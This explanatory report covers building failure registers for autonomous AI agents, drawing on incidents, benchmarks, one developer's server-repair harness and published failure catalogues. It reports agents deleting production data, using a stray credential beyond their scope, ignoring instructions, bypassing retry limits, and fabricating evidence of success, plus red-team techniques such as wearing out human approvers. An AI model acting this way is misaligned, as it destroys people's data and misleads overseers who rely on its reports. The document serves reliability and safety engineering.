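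Backing up every 10 minutes would limit the first loss to about seven orders without shortening the closure. A faster alert would reopen the shop sooner but wouldn't recover any of the 33 orders, so the register should give both figures. It should also count lost time from the failure, because counting from when an engineer starts the restoration would make PocketOS's recovery look like a 30-minute outage.

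Corrupted data is harder to recover from than deleted data because people take longer to notice it. If the agent starts writing wrong delivery addresses at 14:50 and nobody notices until 18:10, the four hourly backups from 15:00 to 18:00 all contain errors. Restoring the 14:00 backup over the live data would discard 4 hours and 10 minutes of orders, about 167 in all, many of them correct. It would be better to restore that backup as a separate copy and use it to repair only the wrong addresses.

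Backups also expire. Railway keeps daily backups for six days and weekly ones for 27 days. If a customer with both kinds notices an error after 10 days, every remaining daily backup contains it, and the last clean weekly backup could be up to 17 days old.

Recovery can weaken a system's protections, for example by bringing back old permissions, so a restoration test should check the protections as well as the data.

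### What would have contained each failure

Both agents had instructions that should have stopped them. It therefore makes sense to assume that agents will fail, as *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* does, and to look for measures that would have worked despite these failures.

**Separate test and production systems** would have prevented the Replit deletion, since the agent was doing development work and didn't need live data. They weren't enough at PocketOS, which already had a staging environment, because the token worked in both. However, test data may lack the unusual cases that break a program in real use. Copying live data into the test system fixes that but exposes customers' details to the agent.

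**Narrow credentials** would have protected PocketOS. Crane complains that Railway's tokens can't be limited at all. Abdelwahab replies that customers can limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the setup screen didn't make this clear. Those limits control where a token works but apparently not what it can do there. A token limited to staging could not have deleted the production volume, but one meant for managing the production system's domains still might have.

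Narrow credentials take more work to manage, and an agent that lacks a permission has to stop and wait for someone to grant it. It may instead look for another credential, as the PocketOS agent did, so the team has to remove stray tokens from every file the agent can read or use tokens that expire quickly.

**Delayed deletion** would have turned the PocketOS deletion into a minor incident, provided the token didn't also allow cancelling the delay. It might not have helped SaaStr, because a delay on deleting a storage volume doesn't protect individual records inside a database. Protecting those records requires snapshots or a database that marks records as deleted and removes them later. Delays add storage costs and get in the way when someone needs to erase data immediately, such as a password saved by mistake.

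**Previews** show the effect of a command before it runs. Railway's dashboard already collected changes into a list for a person to review, but the agent's API call bypassed that step. At SaaStr, a message that a command would delete 1,206 executive records might have led Lemkin to stop it. But a preview is of little use in an overnight run unless the harness waits for someone to read it.

**Requiring approval for irreversible actions** could have stopped both agents if the approval had to come from outside their control. Crane suggests a text message or an email to a person. A box where the user must type "DELETE" offers less protection because an agent can type the word too.

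Approval is the slowest of these measures, and it becomes less reliable as people get used to it. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each request takes 30 seconds to read, the reviewer spends 100 minutes a day reading them. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, the reviewer sees one about every 50 days, after approving thousands of harmless ones, and may well approve the dangerous one too. If the harness asks only about final actions, and there are two a day, the reviewer has time to check each one properly. This is a good reason to use snapshots and delays to move as many actions as possible out of the final class before asking anyone to approve the rest.

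### How well agents recover in tests

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a less dramatic failure, in which a service carries out an action but the confirmation gets lost. For example, an agent charges a customer $1,200 to renew a subscription. The payment goes through, but the agent gets an error message, and if it tries again, it charges the customer twice.

The researchers tested each task in pairs of runs, one normal and one with the fault. This let them separate agents that couldn't do the task from those that could do it but couldn't recover. The main study covered 12 tasks and 2,880 pairs of runs, using two small models from Meta. The agents succeeded in 83.5% of the normal runs. When the normal run succeeded, its paired run with the fault succeeded only 46.7% of the time. Agents that simply tried again repeated an action in 53% of runs.

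Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did no better. They succeeded in 79% of normal runs, but with simple retries they recovered from only 21% of lost confirmations. When the fault came before the action took effect, retrying recovered 78% of the time. Retrying is therefore a good policy only if the action has not taken effect, and an agent that sees only an error message may not know whether it has.

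The best remedy was to make the services support idempotency keys, which are labels that the agent sends with requests so that the service can recognise and ignore repeats. At first, only three of the 12 tasks used services that supported these keys. On those three, the small models recovered every time without repeating any actions. When Sah and colleagues added support to all 12, the commercial models' recovery rate rose from 33% to 97%, also with no repeated actions.

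Keys didn't help when a fault interrupted a multi-step task. On four such tasks, agents that retried never recovered, with or without keys. Agents that first checked the service's state recovered in 26% of runs, all on the same task. On one of the other three tasks, the interrupted run had left a lock file that blocked the next command. To recover, an agent must be able to see what went wrong and have permission to repair it.

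These results come from only 12 tasks on simulated services, with one fault per run, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Despite its name, UndoBench mostly measures whether agents avoid repeating an action, and it didn't test what happens when a compensating action fails.

A team can also build undo into an agent's repairs, with a rule that no repair attempt may leave a service worse than before. The agent makes a short series of changes, and the harness then checks the service's health. If it is worse, the harness undoes the whole series and lets the agent try something else. The rule requires a working undo for every change, so it can't cover a sent email. It also depends on the health check, which can pass even after an agent has deleted the service's backups.

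A team can run a small version of the UndoBench test on its own agent. The team sets up a dummy payment service that accepts a charge but returns an error, gives the agent a bill to pay and counts the charges. More than one charge means the service needs idempotency keys, or the harness has to check for an existing payment before it lets the agent retry.

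## A server-repair agent: seven observed failures and how to test for them

In *Architecture Brief*, Ken Rollins describes gemma-forge, a project in which an AI agent corrects a server's security settings overnight, reflects on each failure and tries again. Rollins works on AI strategy for Dell, but gemma-forge is a personal project, not a Dell product. His field notes cover seven failures, the changes he made to the harness and the tests he ran on those changes, which is most of what a register entry needs.

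The agent is one developer's project, with one model and no comparison group. Rollins says in *Failure Modes in Reflexive Agent Harnesses* that a proper paper would have to compare his design with others. His notes are good evidence that these failures happen, but weak evidence of how common they are elsewhere or how much each remedy helps.

### The planner, worker, evaluator and reflector

The server is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a real one. The agent has to make it comply with 270 rules from a US military security standard. GemmaForge's *System Architecture* lists four roles. Three use the same model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, with different instructions, and the fourth is ordinary software.

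- The **planner** (Rollins calls it the Architect) picks a rule and an approach.
- The **worker** writes a script and runs it on the server through a tool called apply_fix.
- The **evaluator** is the ordinary software. A scanner checks whether the server now meets the rule, and health checks confirm that the server's application still works.
- The **reflector** reads about a failed attempt, suggests why it failed and writes a lesson for the next one.

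If a fix passes, the harness moves on to another rule. If it fails, the harness undoes the change and the worker tries again with the reflector's lesson in its prompt. If the rule's time runs out before a fix passes, the harness "escalates" the rule, which means it leaves the rule for a person.

In April 2026, the agent ran for ten hours, fixed two rules and escalated 26, according to GemmaForge's *The Journey*. Most of the seven failures come from that run.

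### Fifteen tool calls that counted as one attempt

In a single turn, the worker called apply_fix 15 times in 350 seconds. The turn crashed when the calls and their results no longer fitted in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The harness recorded the whole turn as one attempt.

Language models tend to retry when a tool returns an error. That is reasonable for a search assistant trying different queries, but this harness already had its own retry procedure. The worker's 14 extra calls bypassed it and never reached the reflector. At that rate, a limit of three attempts would have allowed 45 calls, so a register entry that listed that limit as containment would have been badly wrong.

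Rollins now allows one tool call per turn. According to *The v3 Fix Pass*, the prompt instructs the worker to call the tool exactly once, and the harness counts calls and intercepts any second one. It then ends the turn, and the normal retry procedure takes over. Rollins estimates that the prompt is 90% effective but gives no measurement. If he is right, about 50 turns in a night of 500 would still include extra calls with the prompt alone.

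During the next overnight run, the worker never attempted a second call, so the cap was never triggered. This suggests the prompt is working, but it isn't evidence that the cap works, since a broken cap would also have recorded zero interventions. Showing that the cap works requires a test that makes the worker attempt a second call.

### The fix that disabled its own undo script

One of the rules forbids administrator access without a password. On Linux, the sudo command runs another command with administrator rights, and the NOPASSWD setting lets an account use sudo without a password. The worker removed this setting, and the server then passed the scanner's check for the rule.

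The health check then failed because it relied on passwordless sudo. The harness tried to undo the fix with a script the worker had written beforehand, but that script also needed passwordless sudo and failed silently. The harness carried on as if it had restored the server. For about seven hours, every attempt hit the error "sudo: a password is required".

The Ethiopian crew had a similar problem with MCAS, because the switches that stopped it also disconnected the motor they needed to recover. Here the worker's fix followed the rule exactly, so a more capable model might well have made the same change.

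The reflector was little help, a failure Rollins lists separately as "diagnostic blindness". Of the night's 226 reflections, 42 attributed the failure to some problem with sudo, and none identified the edited settings file that nobody had restored. If the reflections were spread evenly over the ten hours, about 158 came after sudo stopped working, and roughly three-quarters of those gave another cause. The reflector received only the worker's account of what it had tried, not the state of the server. Rollins therefore added nine checks that run on the server after each failure, before the harness undoes anything. They include checks of sudo, the main services, the disk, the network and recent errors, and the harness passes the results to the reflector.

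Rollins turned to snapshots to replace the undo script. In a design note titled *Improvement*, he explains that the script assumed the worker had written it correctly, sudo still worked, and the server could still write to its disk. A fix could break any of these assumptions. A snapshot is a saved copy of the whole virtual machine, and the software that restores it runs on the host, the physical computer that runs the virtual machine. The worker's tool can reach only the virtual machine, so nothing it breaks there can block the restoration.

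The harness keeps two snapshots. The "baseline" holds the server's original state and never changes. The harness replaces the "progress" snapshot after every successful fix, so that a failure on the third rule doesn't erase the agent's work on the first two. A restoration takes two to five seconds. The next overnight run needed 430 restorations, which took 14 to 36 minutes of its nine and a half hours.

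After each restoration, the harness tries a harmless command with sudo and stops the run if the command fails. Even with the old undo script, this check would have ended the first run as soon as the script failed, instead of letting it continue for seven hours.

### What a snapshot doesn't protect

Restoring a snapshot of the whole machine also returns its database to an earlier state. Rollins wants this on a test server, but on a live one it would erase any orders customers had placed since the snapshot. His snapshots are stored on the same host as the virtual machine, so a host failure could destroy both.

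Restoring a snapshot also cannot take back anything the server has already sent elsewhere. The restored agent can even send it again, as with the duplicate invoice, unless the system keeps a record of what was sent, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

The progress snapshot can also preserve a harmful change if the evaluator passes it. In a later run, the agent correctly applied a rule that locks the server's audit settings. According to *Run 2*, about 44 later rules that needed to change those settings then failed, and Rollins estimates that 20 to 35 of them would otherwise have succeeded. Restoring the progress snapshot after each failure didn't help, because the snapshot included the lock. Rollins's prompt told the planner to leave the locking rule until last, but *Deferred work* reports that the planner ignored the instruction in every run. He solved the problem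 by having the harness withhold the rule from the planner until the others were done.

The survey *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer could undo effects outside the system. Two newer designs resemble gemma-forge in restoring an earlier state while keeping the lessons of the failed attempt. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together and gives it a memory of what it tried. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent requests the rollback itself and has to give a reason. That could save it from pursuing a bad approach for hours, but only if it notices that something is wrong. Rollins's harness restores the server after every failed evaluation, whether or not the agent notices a problem.

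### Reflections that repeated themselves in new words

A reflector that keeps giving the same diagnosis is a sign that the agent is stuck. Rollins's first detector looked for exact matches between the opening sentences of consecutive reflections. It flagged none of the 226 reflections as repetitive, whereas he found 76% repetitive when he inspected them manually.

One rule required a separate disk partition for audit logs, which a script can't create on a running server. The reflector reported this 20 times, but the wording changed each time, for example from "structural disk partitioning requirement" to "requirements" to "hardware/disk partitioning requirement", so the exact comparison never found a match.

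The new detector removes punctuation, common words and plural endings from the last three reflections, then raises an alarm if all three share at least three of the remaining words. The phrases above share exactly three: "disk", "partitioning" and "requirement". When Rollins replayed the night's reflections, the detector flagged the partition rule at its third reflection.

It also flagged 76% of the rules that had at least three reflections, and Rollins therefore calls the detector 76% accurate. But this figure doesn't measure how many rules the detector judged correctly, since a detector that flagged every rule would score 100%. The other 76% figure is a share of reflections, not rules.

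The method can miss a repetition because it treats "config" and "configuration" as different words. It could also raise false alarms, because three different diagnoses of a disk problem may all mention the disk, the partition and the log. Rollins plans to compare meanings with a small language model if the detector misses two obvious repetitions.

Detecting the repetition wouldn't have been enough, because the reflector couldn't change the plan. It identified the partition rule as impossible within 30 seconds, but the worker had been instructed to fix the rule with a script and kept trying for 20 minutes. The planner could have dropped the rule, but it wasn't called again until the attempts were over. The harness now calls the planner after every three failures, or sooner if the detector raises an alarm. The planner can then continue, change the approach or give up.

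### The wrong limit and the silent phase

The remaining two failures concern what the harness counted and what it logged. Rollins originally allowed three retries per rule, a limit he took from research that had to keep resource use low for each task. He found that the agent often didn't try really different approaches until the fourth retry or later, so he replaced the limit with 20 minutes per rule. The longer limit clearly wasn't enough by itself, because it was already in place during the ten-hour run that fixed only two rules. In the second overnight run, which also had the other remedies, four rules succeeded only after 12 to 19 attempts, one of them a second before the time limit. But the longer limit also let the agent spend 69% of the running time on 26 rules it never fixed.

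The seventh failure appeared when Rollins gave the same harness a second job, installing security updates. Some updates take effect only after a restart, so the harness saved them for a batch at the end. The batch ran for 190 seconds and logged only its start and finish. It worked, but anyone watching would have had trouble telling it from a stalled run, and an alarm set to go off after two minutes without a log event would have stopped it needlessly. The harness now logs each step, such as a restart or a completed check.

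### From two fixed rules to 93

Rollins reports in *The Second Overnight Run* that the agent fixed 93 of the 120 rules it attempted in the next overnight run after the changes. He had made five changes at once, including a limit on prompt length, so the result can't show how much each one contributed.

The broken undo script explains only part of the difference between the two runs. It left the agent without working sudo for about seven of the first run's ten hours, but the agent fixed only two rules in the whole run, including the roughly three hours when sudo still worked. At the second run's average speed, it would have fixed about 29 rules in three hours.

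The success rate also depends on which rules the agent attempts. When a later version of the harness worked through all 270 rules for the first time, it fixed 85 (31.5%), according to *The First Complete Run*.

Snapshots also created a new way to lose work. Nine times in the second run, the harness undid a fix that had passed the scanner, because it treated harmless warnings in the server's log as a failure. Accurate failure detection matters more when the undo it triggers is reliable.

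### A complete entry for the broken undo script

The table presents the failure as a register entry. The middle column comes from Rollins's notes. The details in the right-hand column are invented, either to fill gaps in his notes or to add what a team running the agent on a more important server would need.

| Field | From Rollins's notes | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Failure mode 2 | GF-02 |
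| Failure mode | The undo after a failed fix doesn't return the server to its earlier state | The run continues on the damaged server |
| Cause | Known: the fix removed passwordless sudo, which the undo script needed. Possible: a faulty script or a read-only disk | Possible: a damaged snapshot |
| Effect | All later attempts fail; about seven hours lost | On a live server, staff lose administrator access too |
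| Severity | No rating | Medium on a test server (lost time, no lost data); high on a live one |
| Detection signal | A harmless sudo command fails right after a restoration | Two different rules in a row fail with the same access error |
| Alert and recipient | An "environment unrecoverable" event in the run log, with no recipient | Page to the on-call engineer with the rule and snapshot name; to the backup engineer after 15 minutes |
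| Blast radius | One virtual machine | With the sudo check, one failed attempt and the rest of the night's work; without it, every later result is unreliable too |
| Containment | The harness stops the run if the sudo check fails | The worker has no password or network route to the host |
| Rollback | Record the nine checks, then restore the progress snapshot, or the baseline if there is none; 2 to 5 seconds | If both fail, rebuild the machine from a copy on another host; 30 minutes. Neither method recalls messages already sent |
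| Tests | Remove NOPASSWD on purpose. Expected: the checks report broken sudo, and the snapshot restores it | Replace the restoration with a dummy that reports success but does nothing. Expected: the run stops and one page goes out |
| Owner | None named; Rollins is the developer | The engineer who maintains the harness, by name |
| Date last checked | Change made on 11 April 2026, Gemma 4 31B, third version of the harness | 1 October 2026, with the versions of the model, harness and snapshot software |

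The alert field has the largest gap. Rollins writes in *The Virsh Console Fallback* that the right response to a failed restoration is to stop and alert the operator. Stopping the run prevents further damage, but if the only message is a line in a log, the engineer won't find out until morning.

In his account of the second run, Rollins calls running out of context "FM-3", but number 3 on his published list is diagnostic blindness, so a reader who looked up the label would find the wrong remedy.

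### Forcing the failure with a scripted agent

GF-02 is easier to test with a script in place of the model, because a real model might run for hours before it breaks sudo. Understanding Data's *Mock the LLM, Keep the Tools Real* points out that the model's part in an agent's step is to choose tool calls, and that a list of tool calls is data. A test can therefore feed a fixed list to the harness and let the real tools carry it out.

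For GF-02, the list needs only one call, which removes the NOPASSWD setting. The harness then has to detect the damage, stop the worker and restore the server. The test makes the same call each time, so it can reproduce a mistake that the real model makes once in a thousand runs.

To test the cap on tool calls, Rollins combined the real model with dummy tools, one of which always failed. He first gave the worker a loose prompt that told it to try something else after a failure. The worker attempted a second call, and the harness ended the turn. With the strict prompt, the worker stopped after one call, so the cap was never triggered. This second test would have passed even with a broken cap.

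He also tried to make each test check a general property of the harness, whatever might break it, instead of the bug he had just fixed. Examples in *When Testing Becomes Architecture Discovery* include limiting the tool calls in any agent's turn and returning to a known good state after every failed attempt.

### Breaking administrator access on purpose

*The Test Pass in Practice* describes 16 tests that Rollins ran on the virtual machine. He checked the snapshots and the diagnostics, and injected faults by stopping the web server, stopping the database, corrupting a system file and breaking sudo. After each fault, he checked whether the harness recognised the damage and whether a snapshot repaired it. The tests uncovered three problems.

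The first failure was in the test itself. Rollins tried to break sudo with a setting he thought would make it ask for a password, but the existing NOPASSWD setting overrode it, so sudo still worked. If the test had checked only that sudo worked at the end, it would have passed without testing any recovery. An engineer should therefore confirm that the fault is present before checking how the harness responds.

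The harness's health check was also faulty. It treated the application as healthy if the result contained "HEALTHY", so "UNHEALTHY" also passed and a broken server counted as working. The test exposed this only because it produced a result that the check should have rejected.

The third problem was in the backup channel for diagnostics. The harness normally runs its checks over the network, with sudo. If that fails, it is supposed to connect through the virtual machine's console, which the host can reach without the network. When Rollins broke sudo and the harness switched to the console, the connection failed with the message "Connection lost". He suspects the console requires an interactive terminal, which his program didn't provide.

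He documented the console fault but did not repair it. It is reasonable to give the repair a low priority, because the normal check can still report that sudo is broken and the host can restore a snapshot without any response from the server. But the nine checks are meant to explain failures, and most of them are unavailable when neither sudo nor the console works, which is when the server is most badly damaged. A register should list the broken console as a known fault and not count it as a second means of detection.

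Four more tests removed things the harness depends on: the baseline snapshot, the progress snapshot, the connection to the server and the model. The harness handled all four correctly, and the tests took 13 seconds in total.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, also recommend injecting errors to check detection, containment and recovery before similar conditions arise in real use. They cite experiments with faults in an agent's web connections that showed reliability depends on the software around the agent as well as the model. So a team can't rely on another team's test results just because both use the same model.

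### How many runs with the real model

Scripted tests show whether the defences work. To find out how often the real model causes the failure, a team has to run it repeatedly and check for that specific behaviour. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also recommends testing an agent's behaviours.

The 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* after *n* clean runs comes from a short calculation. If the failure has probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

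(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 60 clean runs, the bound is just under 5%, so an agent with a true failure rate of 4% could still pass all 60. If one of the 60 runs fails, the bound rises to about 8%.

The same formula shows how easily a test can miss a rare failure. A failure with a 1% chance per run has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, chance of appearing at least once in 100 runs, so a 100-run test would miss it more than a third of the time. It takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

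| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of seeing a 1% failure at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 45% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 63% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 95% |

Rollins's test of the whole loop on one simple rule took 96 seconds. At that speed, 60 runs take about an hour and a half and 300 take eight hours. Running 300 tests for each entry in a 40-entry register would take 320 hours, so most teams will have to reserve long series of runs for the failures with the worst effects.

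The runs also have to be relevant to the failure. All 430 restorations in the second overnight run worked, but only about ten (2.3%) followed a fix that had damaged the server's health, which is the situation GF-02 describes. Most of the others undid harmless changes that hadn't satisfied the scanner. With about ten successes and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate in that situation is about 26%, compared with 0.7% if all 430 restorations were relevant.

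It is equally important that the runs be independent. Sixty runs with the same rule, prompt and server may show only that the agent handles that rule well. The team should vary the rules and the server's state, and report the results separately for each kind of task.

Safeguards can depend on each other too. If a health check and an undo each fail 1% of the time, they will both fail one time in 10,000, but only if their failures are unrelated. On Rollins's server, one change to sudo disabled both. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that the components are independent.

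For tasks the agent must get right every time, Pan and colleagues suggest reporting how often all of *k* repeated runs succeed. An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs will complete ten independent runs without a failure only about 35% of the time.

### Test coverage for a register

Test coverage for a register is the share of its entries for which the team has tested all three of detection, containment and rollback.

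Separate figures for detection, containment and rollback can be misleading. Suppose a team with 40 entries has tested detection for 30, containment for 28 and rollback for 16. Coverage is at most 40%, because only 16 entries have a tested rollback, and it could be zero if each of those 16 lacks a detection or containment test.

Rollins reports that all 99 of his tests passed after he fixed the problems they found (the counts in his table add up to 100). The next table applies the stricter measure to the three failures described in most detail above, using the tests he describes from before the second overnight run.

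| Failure | Detection | Containment | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many tool calls in one turn | Tested with a dummy tool that always fails | Tested: the harness ended the turn at the second call | Not tested after a capped turn: the dummy tool changed nothing |
| Broken undo script | Tested by breaking sudo | No test in which a restoration leaves sudo broken | Tested: the snapshot restored sudo |
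| Repetitive reflections | Tested on the first night's reflections | Not tested: the trial of the whole loop succeeded at the first attempt, so the harness never called the planner back | Tested: snapshots repaired each kind of damage |

Every test passed, but none of the three counts as covered. The trial of the whole loop used a rule that succeeds at the first attempt, so it can't have exercised the planner's return, although Rollins writes that it did. The second overnight run exercised it 181 times. A dummy tool that changes a file and a dummy restoration that does nothing would be enough to test the other two gaps, and each would probably take less than an hour to write.

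Coverage is the same whether an entry has one gentle test or 300 demanding ones, and it leaves out failures that aren't in the register. The team can exempt entries that have nothing to roll back if it records the reason. Without exemptions, people will invent meaningless tests for these entries to raise the figure.

A coverage figure also applies only to the version the team tested. After a model update, GF-02's scripted tests probably remain valid because they don't use the model, but the team has to repeat the runs that measured how often the worker breaks sudo.

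## Published catalogues of agent failures and how reliably failures are detected

Rollins found his seven failures by running one agent overnight and reading its logs. A team starting a register can save time by borrowing from published catalogues, but these mostly give a name and a remedy for each failure, so the team has to write the rest of the entry. The detection field needs the most work, because recent studies found that people and models often detect an agent's failure too late to save the run and often attribute it to the wrong step.

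### Where four catalogues come from

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) has the best documented origin. It covers systems in which several language model agents share a task, such as one writing code and another checking it. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) analysed 150 traces (complete records of runs) with six expert annotators and sorted the failures into 14 modes. These fall into three categories: faults in the system's design, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of the result. The paper's released data include more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven systems.

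The MAST list suits the kind of system it came from, so borrowing from it involves deleting modes as well as adding them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that three of the modes (a lost conversation history, a restarted conversation and a repeated step) presuppose a shared process and don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) notes that several modes can occur only if agents communicate. An agent working alone can still repeat a step, but it can't ignore advice from another agent.

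Microsoft's taxonomy concentrates on attacks. The company has published lists of AI failures since 2019, according to its *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). Its AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, released the first version of the taxonomy for agents in April 2025. Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper* calls the method a failure mode and effects analysis of current and expected agent designs. The team was mostly predicting failures at that point.

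Version 2 of Microsoft's taxonomy followed in June 2026, after 12 months of red-team attacks on deployed agents. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven failure modes and reports that the attacks confirmed some earlier predictions and refuted others. In one new mode, session context contamination, an attacker uses the early part of a long session to plant information that skews the agent's later decisions, although no single step looks wrong. The failure the red team exploited most consistently was getting past human approval, for instance by wearing people out with requests. Microsoft gives frequencies only in words, such as "very high", and they describe how often skilled attackers succeeded, not how often agents fail in ordinary use.

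Pan and colleagues drew their AI-FMEA table from reliability engineering and published research. Its 12 failure modes cover ordinary prediction models as well as agents. Each mode belongs to one of four levels: a technical component, the agent's working loop, its conduct, or the wider network and its governance. One incident can involve all four. For example, an agent that escapes from a security test finds an open network path, continues past the intended boundary, affects real systems and reveals weak oversight of the test. The levels help assign owners, since the engineer who closes the network path probably can't fix the oversight. But the paper's three case studies concern driverless cars, a classifier and a simulation of perception errors, so the table's usefulness for agents is still unproven.

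Cobus Greyling's list is the closest to a working register for autonomous loops. He published it on GitHub in June 2026 as part of a guide to loop engineering, within days of Osmani's post on the subject. It lists about ten failures, including endless attempts to fix the same bug, progress files that refer to work already finished, and agents editing the same files at the same time. It reads like a practitioner's notes, and in its first week its only supporting case studies were Greyling's own. It's still probably the best place to start for a developer who needs to run an agent right away.

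### Which fields they fill in

| Catalogue | Detection | Blast radius | Rollback | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | Definitions for labelling a finished trace | No | No | No |
| Microsoft's announcement of version 2 | General advice on monitoring sessions and approval requests | Only as a reason for stricter approval | Only reversibility, as a reason for stricter approval | Kinds of attack that testers must cover, without test cases |
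| AI-FMEA | Signals for every mode, without thresholds | No | Listed as a control for unsafe actions | No |
| Greyling's list | Symptoms, some with a number | No, but it recommends budgets and forbidden paths | No, but it recommends separate working copies of the code | No |

The gap in blast radius information is understandable, because blast radius depends on each agent's permissions and speed. The lack of tests is harder to justify, since a catalogue could easily list one fault to inject for each failure mode, which many teams could reuse.

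The detection columns also need work before anyone can use them. For unsafe actions, Pan and colleagues list three signals: the action's target doesn't match the task, the agent accesses a credential, or it attempts a destructive call. All three occurred at PocketOS, where the agent took a token from an unrelated file and deleted the production volume. But detecting them would have helped only if the detector could block the call. The same paper recommends sending every tool call through an independent checkpoint that the agent can't disable, which a team would need to build.

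Greyling defines an endless repair loop as five or more attempts on the same problem and recommends stopping at about three. He also recommends an alert if a request for human help waits longer than 24 hours. These are sensible defaults, but they aren't based on measurements. A limit of three attempts would have stopped Rollins's agent from fixing four rules that took it 12 to 19 attempts.

Severity ratings deserve the most suspicion because they are often just the author's judgement. Greyling rates failures from S1 (annoying) to S3 (critical) and puts wasted tokens at S1, but by his guide's estimate a poorly designed loop can use about five million tokens a day, which might be more than annoying for a small company. MAST and AI-FMEA don't rate severity, and Pan and colleagues describe a standard set of severity classes as future work. A team can copy a failure mode from a catalogue, but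 it should rate the severity again for its own agent.

### One failure in four catalogues

Suppose one agent repairs a bug, a second agent checks the repair and approves it, and the automated tests then fail.

In MAST, this is failure mode 3.3 (incorrect verification) if the checker examined the repair and reached the wrong conclusion. Mode 3.2 (no or incomplete verification) fits better if the checker never ran the tests. Someone has to read the trace to tell which happened.

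Greyling calls the failure "verifier theater" and rates it S2 (harmful). He proposes making the checker run the tests and report the output, telling it to look for reasons to reject the work, and giving it a different model and context from the agent that did the repair.

AI-FMEA has no row for a failed verifier. The closest row is unsound reasoning, but one of its signals is a disagreement between the agent's steps and a verifier, which doesn't help when the verifier has failed. An analyst who knew the cause could classify the failure better using the four levels. Skipped validation is a working-loop failure, and two agents making the same mistake because they share a model is a network failure.

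None of the seven failure modes that Microsoft added in 2026 covers an honest mistake. If the checker had approved the code because an attacker hid an instruction in it, the failure might count as goal hijacking, in which instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent.

A register should therefore name the behaviour, such as "the checker approves a change that fails the tests", and list the catalogue labels beside it. The team still has to write the other fields. In this example, the signal is a failed test after an approval. The blast radius is everything merged or released between the approval and the failed test, which is nothing if the harness blocks merging until the tests pass. To test the checker, an engineer could give it 20 changes with known defects and 20 sound ones. The sound ones are needed because a checker that rejected everything would also catch all 20 defective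 changes.

Incorrect verification is common enough to deserve an entry. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that carry out investigations and found incorrect verification in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful runs with Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. An alarm for every incorrect verification would therefore go off in half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs.

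### How consistently people and models apply the labels

Counting failures by mode is useful only if two people would file the same failure under the same mode. Researchers usually measure this with Cohen's kappa (κ), which compares how often two people agree with how often they would agree by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Cemri and colleagues report a high κ of 0.88 for MAST, but it rests on only 15 traces, and annotators who had worked on the definitions would probably agree more than newcomers. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reduced MAST to four broader categories, and its three annotators practised on examples before labelling runs independently. Their Fleiss' κ, a version for more than two annotators, was 0.62 for the main category of each failure. In 74% of cases, all three chose the same point in the run to repair. Choosing one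 main category is harder than saying whether each category applies, which may partly explain the lower κ, but people using a register have to make this kind of choice.

Cemri and colleagues also built an automated annotator, a language model that labels each failure mode in a trace as present or absent. Measured against the human experts' labels, it had an accuracy of 94%, a precision of 0.833 and a recall of 0.77. About one in six of the failures it reported were false positives, and it missed nearly one in four of the failures the experts had identified.

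The accuracy sounds much better than the other two figures because most failure modes are absent from most traces. The three figures together imply that a mode was present in only about 16% of the decisions, so a program that always answered "absent" would have been right 84% of the time. κ corrects for this. Chance agreement here works out at about 74%, which gives

κ = (0.94 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.77

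That matches the published value. An annotator like this is reliable enough to show a team which failures are most common across several hundred runs, but not to justify closing an entry because the failure didn't appear in last week's traces.

*Ask Your Advisor* describes a newer application and reports 87.5% exact agreement on the main label of each failed run. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 94%, because choosing one label out of 14 is a different task from giving 14 yes-or-no answers.

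### When a failure becomes visible

All of these labels describe finished runs, but a detection signal has to work while the agent is still running, when the failure may already have been hidden for some time.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, measured how long. They collected runs of 89 command-line tasks by seven models in three harnesses, and analysed 1,794 of them, with more than 63,000 steps. Of these runs, 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then reviewed each failed run in full and settled them. They marked three points:

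- **The decisive error** is the mistake that eventually made the run fail. Half of the failed runs had made it by step 7.
- **The point of no return** is the step after which the agent never recovered. The median was about step 12.
- **The first visible sign** is the first outside evidence of trouble, such as an error message. The median was about step 16.

The median failed run lasted 27 steps. In one example, an agent tried to move into a code repository at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It spent the next 20 steps building a website in the wrong folder, and found out only at step 23, when it tried to save its work and got the message "not a git repository".

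People rarely have long to intervene. The median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return was one step. (The medians for the two events are five steps apart, but the gap is measured within each run.) In 39% of failed runs there was no gap, while in about 20% the agent could still have recovered more than ten steps after the error.

Error messages are also a poor way to detect failures, because they appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. However, agents acted on at least one error signal before the point of no return in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones. An agent's own report is even less reliable, since 26% of failed runs included fabricated evidence of success, usually starting at or after the point of no return.

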